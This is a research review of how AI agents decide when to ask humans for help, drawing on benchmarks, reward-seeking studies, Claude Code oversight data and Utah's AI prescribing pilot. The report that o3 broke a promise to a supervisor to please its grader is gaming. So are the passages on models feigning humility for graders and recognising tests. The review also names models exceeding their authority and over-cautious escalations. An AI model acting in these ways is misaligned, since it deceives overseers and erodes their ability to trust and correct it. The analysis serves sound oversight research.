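Educators could measure this better with a simulation. They would give the same residents a set of cases under two different attendings and at two different hours, then work out how much of the variation in calls comes from the resident, the case, the attending and the hour. If most of the variation came from the attending, a hospital would gain more by changing how attendings respond than by retraining residents.

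Researchers can already make a similar comparison for AI models. Trinh and colleagues list Ask-F1 scores, which measure how well an agent asks about gaps in a task, for ten models on both database and coding tasks. Kimi-k2.6 scored 52% on databases but only 22% on coding, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 22% on databases and 33% on coding. The correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from their figures, is about 0.4. With only ten models, that could easily be chance, so the scores are weak evidence that asking well is a single general skill.

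### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tried to teach this skill to a model, Qwen3 32B. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. They trained separate versions on database and coding tasks, each with 120 training tasks and 30 held-out test tasks.

The model earned 0.3 points for each question about one of the task's blockers and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also earned a bonus equal to the fraction of blockers it had asked about, up to one point.

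This reward sets a threshold for asking. In a task with four blockers, each new one adds 0.25 to the final reward, so a question that finds it is worth 0.55 in total. If a question has a chance *q* of finding a new blocker, it raises the expected reward when

0.55*q* > 0.1(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above about 15%. Such a low threshold makes sense in HiL-Bench, where one missed blocker ruins the task. But a model whose questions succeed less often than that earns more by asking nothing. The same reward could therefore have taught silence to a model that began by asking badly.

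After training, the model's precision and recall both improved on held-out tasks from the same domain. The model also solved more tasks, although it was not rewarded for solving them. Training on databases improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller than those within a domain.

The paper describes and plots the gains but does not give their size in numbers. The test also had only 30 tasks, so a model that solves three of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 2% to 27%. The recall results are more reliable because the 30 tasks contain more than 100 blockers.

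The experiment is good evidence of transfer to new tasks of the same type and some evidence of transfer to a new domain. Trinh and colleagues go further and conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone, rather than learning habits specific to one domain. That doesn't follow, because the model used the same question tool in both domains, the same simulated person answered, and annotators had created the same three types of gap under the same quality rules.

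The model could have improved in both domains by learning habits that suit this test, without learning to recognise what it doesn't know. Nearly every task has three to five gaps, so it helps to keep asking. The simulated person rejects broad questions, so it also helps to ask about one detail at a time. Asking narrower questions would raise precision, which asking more questions would not do by itself.

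Researchers could test whether good escalation carries over to new situations by including some tasks that leave nothing out. A model that has only learned to expect missing information would still ask questions on these tasks. Researchers could also remove the question tool and see whether the model writes to a colleague instead, or give it a task in which it has every fact but lacks permission.

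### A rule that needs a number

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to decide when to escalate by showing it worked reasoning for predictions about hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments. Each example answer used the accuracy stated in a hint to work out the chance of error, then multiplied it by how many times worse a mistake was than a call for help. If the result was above one, the model should call for help. This rule is another form of the threshold formula.

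The trained model chose correctly between acting and calling for help in every test case about which film a viewer would prefer, a subject absent from its training. There were 300 cases in each of three wordings, and the penalty for a mistake ranged from two to 50 times the penalty for a call. With prompting alone, the same model had chosen correctly in only 78.8% of other cases, where the penalty for a mistake was always four times that for a call.

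The researchers then removed the hint, which included the stated accuracy. Correct decisions on hotels and loans, which were both in the training data, fell from 100% to about 84%. The model still followed the template, but it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

Even the 84% makes the model look better than it is, because some decisions come out right even when the model makes up a wrong number for its accuracy. Suppose its real accuracy is 70% and it writes 80%. If a mistake is as bad as 50 calls for help, the model calculates the expected harm of acting alone as 10 calls instead of 15. Both are more than one call, so it rightly calls for help. If a mistake is as bad as four calls, it calculates 0.8 instead of 1.2, and wrongly acts alone. When mistakes were as bad as four calls, only 48–68% of the model's decisions were correct.

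The model had learned to apply a rule to a number it was given, and the rule transferred perfectly because the arithmetic is the same for films as for loans. It had not learned to judge its own chance of being right. A resident with the same training would need someone to tell them how likely they were to be wrong before they could decide whether to call for help.

This is still useful if a developer can get the number from somewhere else. Shaikh's software, for example, estimated a coding model's chance of success from the probabilities of its next words. But the estimate would also have to stay accurate on unfamiliar tasks, or the model would calculate correctly from a misleading number.

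### Unfamiliar environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such signals of doubt are useful when an agent's surroundings change. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, uses small agents that solve mazes, play video games or control a simulated robot arm. Each agent, called the novice, first masters one version of a task alone. It then faces a changed version, such as a larger maze, a harder game level or blocks in new colours. An expert is now available, with a penalty for using it, and at every step a separate policy decides whether the novice or the expert is in control.

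The novice never works with the expert during training, so the researchers tested policies in a rehearsal on the familiar tasks. The novice played the expert, and a deliberately undertrained copy of it played the novice. The researchers picked the policy that did best.

One study compared 23 methods for deciding when a novice agent should call an expert, across 19 environments. Some methods called the expert when the novice had low confidence in its next action, and others when the scene looked unlike anything in its training. No method performed best in more than three environments. In several environments, calling the expert at random, at a rate chosen during practice runs, beat more sophisticated methods.

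Asking for help at random can do well because a novice's confidence may be misleading in an unfamiliar environment. If the novice is sure of a wrong turn in a new maze, a policy that relies on that confidence won't call the expert, but a random policy sometimes will.

The rehearsal worked fairly well, since picking policies with full knowledge of the real test improved the results little in most environments. The bigger weakness was the set of policies to choose from. In ten of the 19 environments, a policy trained directly with the expert in the changed environment did substantially better, so there were useful patterns of asking for help that simple thresholds on confidence or novelty did not capture.

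Danesh and colleagues also found that, in 15 environments, these directly trained policies did better when they could see the environment itself than when they had only the novice's internal signals. They suggest that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't develop signs of uncertainty that are both useful and easy to read. If so, developers would have to make asking for help part of the training instead of adding a threshold afterwards.

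These agents are much simpler than a language model, which may have seen descriptions of people asking for help in thousands of settings. The experts were also computer programs, and each call carried a fixed penalty. But the benchmark is realistic in a way that HiL-Bench isn't, because the agent has to ask for help in an environment where it has never practised asking.

### Asking for a better picture

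In *ProactiveBench*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask for help in two situations and tested them in five others. A model is asked what is in a picture that doesn't contain enough information to tell. If blocks hide an object, for example, the model can ask the user to move them and then gets a new picture. In the main version of the test, the model chooses from a list of four possible answers, one or more requests and an option to say it doesn't know.

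The researchers tested 22 models, including GPT-5.2 and o4-mini. On average, the models recognised 79.8% of the objects they could see clearly, but their accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower when they had to ask first. When objects were behind blocks, the models were right 8.2% of the time, compared with 98.3% when nothing was in the way.

Some models requested help more than others, but often regardless of whether the request made sense. When De Min and colleagues replaced the sensible requests with useless ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch, one model chose a request more often (49% instead of 37%). Hints that a request might help led models to make more requests, but raised average accuracy only to 25.8%, no better than chance. In 16% of cases with a hint, the model kept making requests until it reached the limit.

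De Min and colleagues then trained two of the models with reinforcement learning, using only sketches and closely cropped photographs. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports that the training set had about 27,000 examples. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned nothing, and a valid request earned 0.5, 0.75 or one point, depending on the run.

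The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B when a request earned 0.75.

| What makes the picture hard | In the training? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Requests per case after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished sketch | Yes | 7.9% | 46.2% | 2.0 |
| Close crop of a photograph | Yes | 6.3% | 49.4% | 0.8 |
| Object behind blocks | No | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.2 |
| Person hidden in a video | No | 9.5% | 38.1% | 0.9 |
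| Uninformative angle | No | 4.9% | 17.4% | 0.2 |
| Poor image quality | No | 35.9% | 50.1% | 2.4 |
| Wrong moment in a video | No | 12.4% | 55.6% | 1.7 |

Accuracy rose by an average of about 41 percentage points in the two trained situations and 22 points in the five new ones, so more than half of the gain carried over, though unevenly. The model learned to ask for another moment in a video but seldom asked anyone to move the blocks hiding an object, even though it recognised every object once the blocks were moved.

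Some of the improvement may have come from guessing. The training didn't reward a model for saying "I don't know", so a model that used to decline could gain accuracy by picking one of the four answers. This could explain part of the rise where the trained model made few requests, as with blocks and uninformative angles. The researchers could check by counting only the cases where the model asked before answering. They could also offer the trained models the useless requests again and see whether the models refuse them.

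The reward for a request also sets the escalation threshold. A model that is 60% sure of an answer earns 0.6 points on average by giving it, so it should answer if a request earns 0.5 and ask if a request earns 0.75. If a request earns a full point, the model has no reason to answer unless it is certain.

The habit of making too many requests to the user carried over to new situations as readily as the useful habit of asking did. When a request earned the same reward as a correct answer, Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 0.4 requests per case to 15.1. On videos that started at the wrong moment, it averaged 18.6 requests and its accuracy fell to 5.4%.

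The same equal reward did not produce a flood of requests in the other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which made only 3.7 per case after training. Its average accuracy rose from 4.5% to 40.7%, higher than any of the 22 untrained models. A developer who tried equal rewards on this model alone might have concluded that they were safe, but its training may have stopped before it learned to always ask.

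ProactiveBench shows transfer to new situations more clearly than HiL-Bench does, because the trained models had to choose requests that were not in their training. But they always chose from a list of possible requests, whereas a resident on a ward has to think of asking for a scan without seeing it listed.

### Pleasing the grader

A model can also transfer well without having learned when help is needed. In HiL-Bench, a program determines which questions earn a reward. A model could learn to work out which questions the program rewards and ask those. As long as the program rewards only useful questions, this model would behave exactly like one that asks because information is missing. Its behaviour would also transfer from databases to coding, since the same program scores both.

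*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the process that scores its work. Such a model may do badly when the grader is flawed or absent, because it was never trying to do what the developer wanted.

To detect reward-seeking, the researchers change what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers use documents because a model might disbelieve preferences stated in its instructions, or realise that it is taking a test.

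Both copies then get a coding task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. In an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the model became much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

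Developers could adapt this test to calls for help. They would teach one copy of an agent that graders reward finishing without questions but users welcome questions, and teach another copy the reverse. They would then give both copies tasks that lack a fact only a person could supply. If the agent asks because it needs the fact, both copies should ask, though the one that thinks users dislike questions may ask somewhat less. If it asks to please the grader, the copy that thinks graders dislike questions should stop asking.

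Adding complete tasks to the test would expose an agent that asks out of habit, but it would not be enough to separate the two explanations. A reward-seeking agent could work out that the grader now rewards restraint and behave perfectly. A resident who calls only because the attending who writes the evaluations likes calls could adapt in the same way. That motive would show when an attending with the opposite preference took over.

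An agent can also pick up a bad habit without any concept of a grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that when small language models were trained, traits that merely accompanied good answers became more common, while those that accompanied bad answers became rarer. For instance, if useful questions in HiL-Bench tended to be short and to come early, the model might learn to ask short, early questions whether or not they were useful.

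The same study found that a trait cannot spread if no answer displays it. So a model that never asks questions cannot learn to ask from rewards alone, because there is no question to reward. Developers would first have to get it to ask occasionally, perhaps by showing it examples.

Training on more varied tasks could prevent narrow habits, since a trick that works for databases may fail for travel bookings. But it may also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because pleasing the grader works in every task that has one. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue for this second effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test arguments like this one.

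It is not clear how common the problem is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Broad training can also have good effects. OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and epistemic humility (recognising the limits of one's knowledge), and found evidence that a small amount of this training can improve behaviour more widely. Humility in conversation differs from stopping to ask during a task, but the two are similar enough that developers should test whether one leads to the other.

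For HiL-Bench, simple habits are a more likely explanation than reward-seeking, because the training used only 120 tasks per domain and the o3 results suggest that reward-seeking grows over a long training run. Reward-seeking could become more likely if a large developer added a reward for good questions to its main training.

### From tests to real use

None of these training experiments included real users. HiL-Bench used simulated people to answer questions, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju took the right answers from recorded decisions, and ProactiveBench drew its new pictures from existing collections.

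How often an agent needs to ask a question changes between training and real use. Suppose every training task has gaps, and an agent learns to start each task with the same question, which is relevant half the time. Excluding the final reward, each question earns an average of 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 points. In an office where only one task in ten has gaps, about 5% of the questions would be relevant. Users would find the rest useless, and the habit would lose an average of 0.08 points per question.

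Agents also run in different software in real use than in research. The follow-up to HiL-Bench found that the same kind of agent could go from asking almost no questions to several per task when researchers changed its instructions and the tool it used to ask them. A company that trains an agent in research software should therefore repeat the test in the product its customers will use.

A field trial would be the most direct test. The company would randomly give some users the trained agent and others the original, then have experts review a sample of finished tasks from both groups. If the trained agent skipped fewer necessary questions without asking more needless ones, its better judgement would have carried over to real work. The experts should review ordinary tasks after they are finished rather than submit specially designed ones, because models can recognise a test. When Højmark and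 colleagues stated conflicting preferences openly, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict as a test and followed the users.

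## Who answers the call, and whether a good record should earn an agent more independence

A field trial with real users would also test the people who answer an agent's questions. A well-timed call for help does little good if the person answers wrongly or without reading the question.

### What trainees do with the answer

For *With a grain of salt?* (2020), Sturman, Jorm and Parker held five focus groups with 16 trainee family doctors in Brisbane. These trainees see patients alone, usually with a supervisor elsewhere in the building. They preferred supervisors who answered promptly and knew the subject, and avoided those who had given poor advice or embarrassed them in front of a patient. One trainee said his ego was "shredded" whenever his supervisor made a show of expertise. Another had little contact with this year's supervisor and seldom called.

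Several trainees doubted the advice they received. Some supervisors told them to prescribe antibiotics that the trainees thought unnecessary, and others told them to treat patients at home whom the trainees would have sent to hospital. A few trainees agreed to home treatment despite their misgivings, then had to track patients down after hours because test results showed that they needed urgent admission. But other trainees followed similar advice, saw their patients do well and changed how they practised. A trainee's doubt is therefore not a reliable sign that the supervisor is wrong.

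Several trainees had ignored advice, sometimes after getting a second opinion, and several had hidden this from their supervisor. The supervisor would remember that the trainee asked for help without knowing that the trainee ignored the advice. The trainees volunteered and spoke in front of people they knew, so the study can't show how common this is.

An annoyed user has less influence on an agent than an annoyed supervisor has on a trainee, because the user's reaction usually doesn't carry over to the agent's next session unless the product stores it or the developer trains on it. Users discourage questions more directly, through instructions and settings.

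How an agent should treat a doubtful answer depends on whether it asked for advice or permission. If it asked for advice about a bug and the advice looks wrong, it can say so and run a test. If it asked for permission to delete a folder and the user refused, it should leave the folder in place even if it disagrees. Either way, it should report what it did, which some of the trainees failed to do.

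### Approving without reading

People who answer an agent often get far more requests than an attending does. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

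The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring a person's approval as well as the check would have raised the number stopped only slightly, from 937 to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default, and did not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same test. Still, the testers missed so many commands that a company should not rely on human approval as its main protection.

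The decline over a session also complicates the formula for when to call, because the formula treats each call separately. A needless request takes a few seconds of the user's time and may also make the user less likely to read the next one.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since plans probably give them more to disagree with. But users can also judge a plan by what they want, which they know well.

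### Facts and expertise

A person can give an agent a private fact or a preference, such as which of two customers named Smith an email is for. The person can also offer expertise, such as how to fix a program that keeps running out of memory. Residents mostly call for expertise, while agents often need facts, and this difference matters more as agents improve.

Shaikh's version of the formula, which allows for a helper who may be wrong, shows why. Suppose a mistake is as bad as 20 calls and no work remains. An agent should then call when its chance of being right is more than five percentage points below the helper's. If the user would fix the memory problem correctly 90% of the time, an agent that is right 70% of the time should call, but a later model that is right 92% of the time should not. The same improvement doesn't help with the email, because the agent still has a 50% chance of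 picking the right Smith, while the user is almost certain to know.

Claude Code's own stops suggest that agents already ask mainly for things that only the user has. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, a turn being the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. The most common were these:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
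| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A user doesn't need to be a better programmer than the agent to supply a password or explain a vague request. A choice between approaches is harder to classify, because it may depend on the user's preferences or on technical knowledge the user lacks.

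If the user can't judge the options, they will probably accept whatever the agent recommends. The call then makes the user responsible for the decision without adding a real check. The agent can often avoid this by asking about the consequences of each option. Few shop owners can choose between two database designs, but most can say whether they would rather pay twice as much each month or risk losing a minute of orders when a server fails.

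A person who is right less often than an agent can still catch its errors if the two make different mistakes, which is why the trainees in Brisbane often wanted a second opinion. But a second opinion may add little when the person is barely looking, as when testers caught six of the 116 commands. Anthropic also points out that people can check software by running it, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may require as much expertise as doing the work.

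A more capable agent may also need to ask for fewer facts, because it can find some of them in old messages or records. But it can't give itself permission, so calls about who has the right to decide are likely to outlast calls for technical advice.

### How users already give agents independence

Users give an agent more independence without any formal decision. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. When the study ended in early 2026, users still had to approve each action by default, so they had chosen to let the agent run without approval.

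Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. According to Anthropic, this is because new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. An attending does something similar when they stop watching every examination but still drop in on the ward.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Harder tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent with no sense of its own uncertainty could still ask more questions on them.

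These figures can't show whether the users' trust was justified. The analysis of experience covered people who had signed up since late September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had used the tool about five times a day. People who found it unreliable would probably have stopped long before reaching that number. Experienced users may also have interrupted more often because they set harder tasks.

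Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But intervening less is an improvement only if people still notice the agent's mistakes.

Among businesses and developers that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, human supervision was also less common on harder tasks. People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved.

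### Proposals to entrust tasks to AI

In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, medical educators Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) propose a more deliberate way to grant independence. Educators would entrust AI tools with particular tasks, as they do with trainees. They would assess a tool's ability, integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (whether it follows ethical principles), then use an entrustment scale designed for AI to decide how large a role the tool should have. The proposal is for tasks in medical education, such as screening medical school applications, so applying the framework to agents that treat patients or edit files goes beyond it.

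Others want to license AI systems that care for patients. Bressman and colleagues proposed this in 2025 in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, which Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises. An AI system would pass national tests, then complete an AI "residency", working under supervision in an approved health system. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. A board could later put it on probation, or suspend or revoke its licence.

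Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes an AI model in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The model would have to at least match the median human candidate's score on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. It might then get a licence to take histories and recommend next steps in that clinic, but not to prescribe alone. The licence would expire after a year or two, and the model would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

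The best argument for these proposals is that the alternatives are worse. A person can't read every request, and users who tire of approving them already give agents more freedom, often without knowing how many questions the agent should have asked. Entrustment would make that decision explicit, evidence-based, limited to one kind of task and reversible. It also suits general-purpose models better than a single approval does, since the same model may be excellent at summarising records and poor at choosing drugs.

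An agent could also build a much more complete record than a resident. Software can save every step it takes, including the times it didn't call for help. An attending has to judge a resident from a few weeks of shared shifts and whatever the resident chose to mention.

Residents are given independence partly because they need it to become doctors who can practise alone. That reason doesn't apply to agents. In *How supervisor trust affects early residents' learning and patient care* (Gin, Tsoi and colleagues, 2021), 21 paediatric residents described times when a more senior resident had trusted them too little, too much or about right. Well-judged trust helped them learn and gave them confidence, while too little made them feel belittled. Too much sometimes pushed them to work things out, but one said it felt like "learning in the dark". An agent doesn't improve just because its user stops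 checking, so the case for its independence has to rest on what other people gain, such as saved time or an earlier appointment.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has begun to test this kind of graded independence. In January 2026, it allowed the company Doctronic to use an AI system to renew prescriptions. The system may not start new drugs, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. During the first phase, a physician reviews every request.

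TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports on the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

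These percentages are enough to fill in all four boxes for over-asking and under-asking. For every 1,000 cases, they work out as follows.

| Physician's view | AI escalated | AI recommended renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Case needed more than a routine renewal | 193 | 65 |
| Routine renewal was fine | 87 | 655 |

The AI escalated 193 (75%) of the 258 cases that needed it, and 87 that didn't. The state's AI office said that overcaution was welcome in a new system. The 65 cases the AI failed to escalate deserve more attention, because in a later phase nobody would review such cases before the patient got the drug. Some may have been minor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says that the disagreements reported by then carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk and that nobody had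 reported a serious safety incident.

The table could still make the system look better than it is. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, that the sample was small, and that the state has started an independent review. The physicians also relied on the information the AI had collected, so if it failed to ask a patient about dizziness, they might see nothing wrong. And someone who agrees with nine out of ten recommendations may start approving them by habit. The reviewers could test for this by adding a few renewals known to be unsafe, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

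Accounts differ on how much evidence the system needs before physicians stop checking in advance. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, describes a first phase of 250 patients and a second phase in which physicians review renewals afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. Fortune (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and 10% of later cases.

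The difference matters because the pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). If each of 250 patients renewed one drug, the system would have handled an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Under a single count for all drugs, a good record on common blood pressure tablets would count towards independence on a drug the system had never renewed. Counting by category is closer to entrustment, which depends on the task.

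In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board questioned whether renewal is a routine task and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that each renewal calls for a clinical reassessment, including a check for side effects and new drug interactions. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That answers the worry about the first phase, but the board's objection will become more serious when the advance reviews stop. By October, the experiment had grown to include pilots by four companies, and two health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

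### Objections to trusting an agent's record

An agent's record reflects a particular model running in particular software, and both can change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority. In commentary cited by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford University warns that once an organisation has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny.

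A resident may be exhausted or move to a hospital with different equipment, but is still the same person the attending has worked with. An agent may be replaced by a new version, and the safest policy is to treat that version like a new resident who comes with a good reference. Bressman and colleagues would repeat the tests every year, which is too slow if the developer replaces the model every few months. Developers can give the new version the same saved cases as the old one and compare when each calls for help, which attendings can't do because they can't repeat last year's shifts for a new resident. Developers would also need to add new cases, because the old ones might have been included in the new version's training data.

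An agent might also learn to sound humble without learning when it needs help. Training rewards what graders can see, so a model that has learned to please them could express doubt whenever it expects to be graded. Residents have a similar motive, and the trainees in Brisbane wanted both to be safe and to show their supervisors, their patients and the legal system that they were. Their calls may still have been useful. But a resident risks some credibility by admitting ignorance, which makes the admission a little more convincing than the same words from an agent that risks nothing.

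A supervisor can remedy both problems by ignoring the tone and checking the cases. This means asking whether each call was needed and reviewing a random sample of ordinary cases in which nobody called. An agent that only sounds humble will do badly in that sample.

A fault in an agent can also affect many more cases than a fault in a resident. Suppose a model mishandles a rare combination of drugs that appears in one case in 10,000. A resident with the same gap who sees 3,000 patients a year will meet it about once every three years. If 1,000 copies of the model each handle 100 cases a day, they will meet it about ten times a day and get it wrong every time. Residents from one programme can share a mistake too, such as an outdated dose they were all taught, but they are more likely to differ, and one of them may notice.

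Scale also makes faults easier to find and fix. Ten identical errors a day form a pattern an investigator can spot, and one correction can reach every copy of the agent, whereas correcting a resident changes only that resident. But the correction comes after the harm, and only if someone is looking for errors. A developer could limit the damage by first giving more independence to a small share of the copies, then checking the cases in which they didn't call for help before extending it to the rest.

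Finally, an agent has no licence, income or reputation to lose. People may trust a resident partly because the resident will suffer for a reckless decision. Penalties can fall on companies instead. Under Bressman and colleagues' proposal, a supervising clinician and institution would be liable for an AI system's riskier functions, and the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy. A public database would list models that a board had disciplined. Suspending a model would also protect patients, even though the model wouldn't fear suspension.

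This reply works only if regulators impose penalties. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, and Mello thinks the contract is unclear about the company's accountability if a patient is injured. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, sets out three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy for clinical AI. Its governing board would need a two-thirds majority for any rule that restricts what AI may do, whereas an attending who loses confidence in a resident can supervise more closely that same night.

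Personal consequences are a mixed blessing in any case, since they also make some residents afraid to call.

### What a useful record would contain

A count of good calls is a poor basis for independence. It would favour an agent that calls constantly, and it would leave out every occasion when the agent should have called. A supervisor would need to know:

- which tasks the agent did, with which model version, software and instructions
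- how much harm a mistake could have done, and whether anyone could have undone it
- how many calls the agent missed, based on a check of cases in which it stayed silent
- how many of its calls were needless
- whether the person who answered read the question and was able to judge it

The last item guards against crediting the agent for a careless person's approval. It also helps a company see whether the agent or its supervisors need to change. Ask-F1 measures needless questions and unresolved gaps, but not the harm either could do.

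The record would have to be long. To be 95% confident that an agent misses fewer than 1% of the calls it should make, a company would need to see it make about 300 necessary calls without missing one. If one task in ten needs a call, that means about 3,000 tasks. No attending has that much evidence about a resident, which is one reason attendings rely on general impressions of character. A widely used agent could do 3,000 tasks in a day, although an expert would still have to check them.

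Evidence about an agent's judgment builds up most slowly for irreversible actions, where it matters most. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its developer service are irreversible. At that rate, an agent would take 37,500 actions before it had faced 300 irreversible ones, and only some of those would have required a call for help. A single score that also counted its thousands of harmless edits would hide how little anyone knew about its deletions and payments. A company could get some of the missing evidence from simulated cases and keep requiring approval for irreversible actions until it had enough.

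An agent should also be able to lose independence because of its record. In a simple version of this, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent can't make progress. A company could apply the same idea over months, so that one serious failure to call for help returned the agent to closer supervision for that kind of task but not for others.
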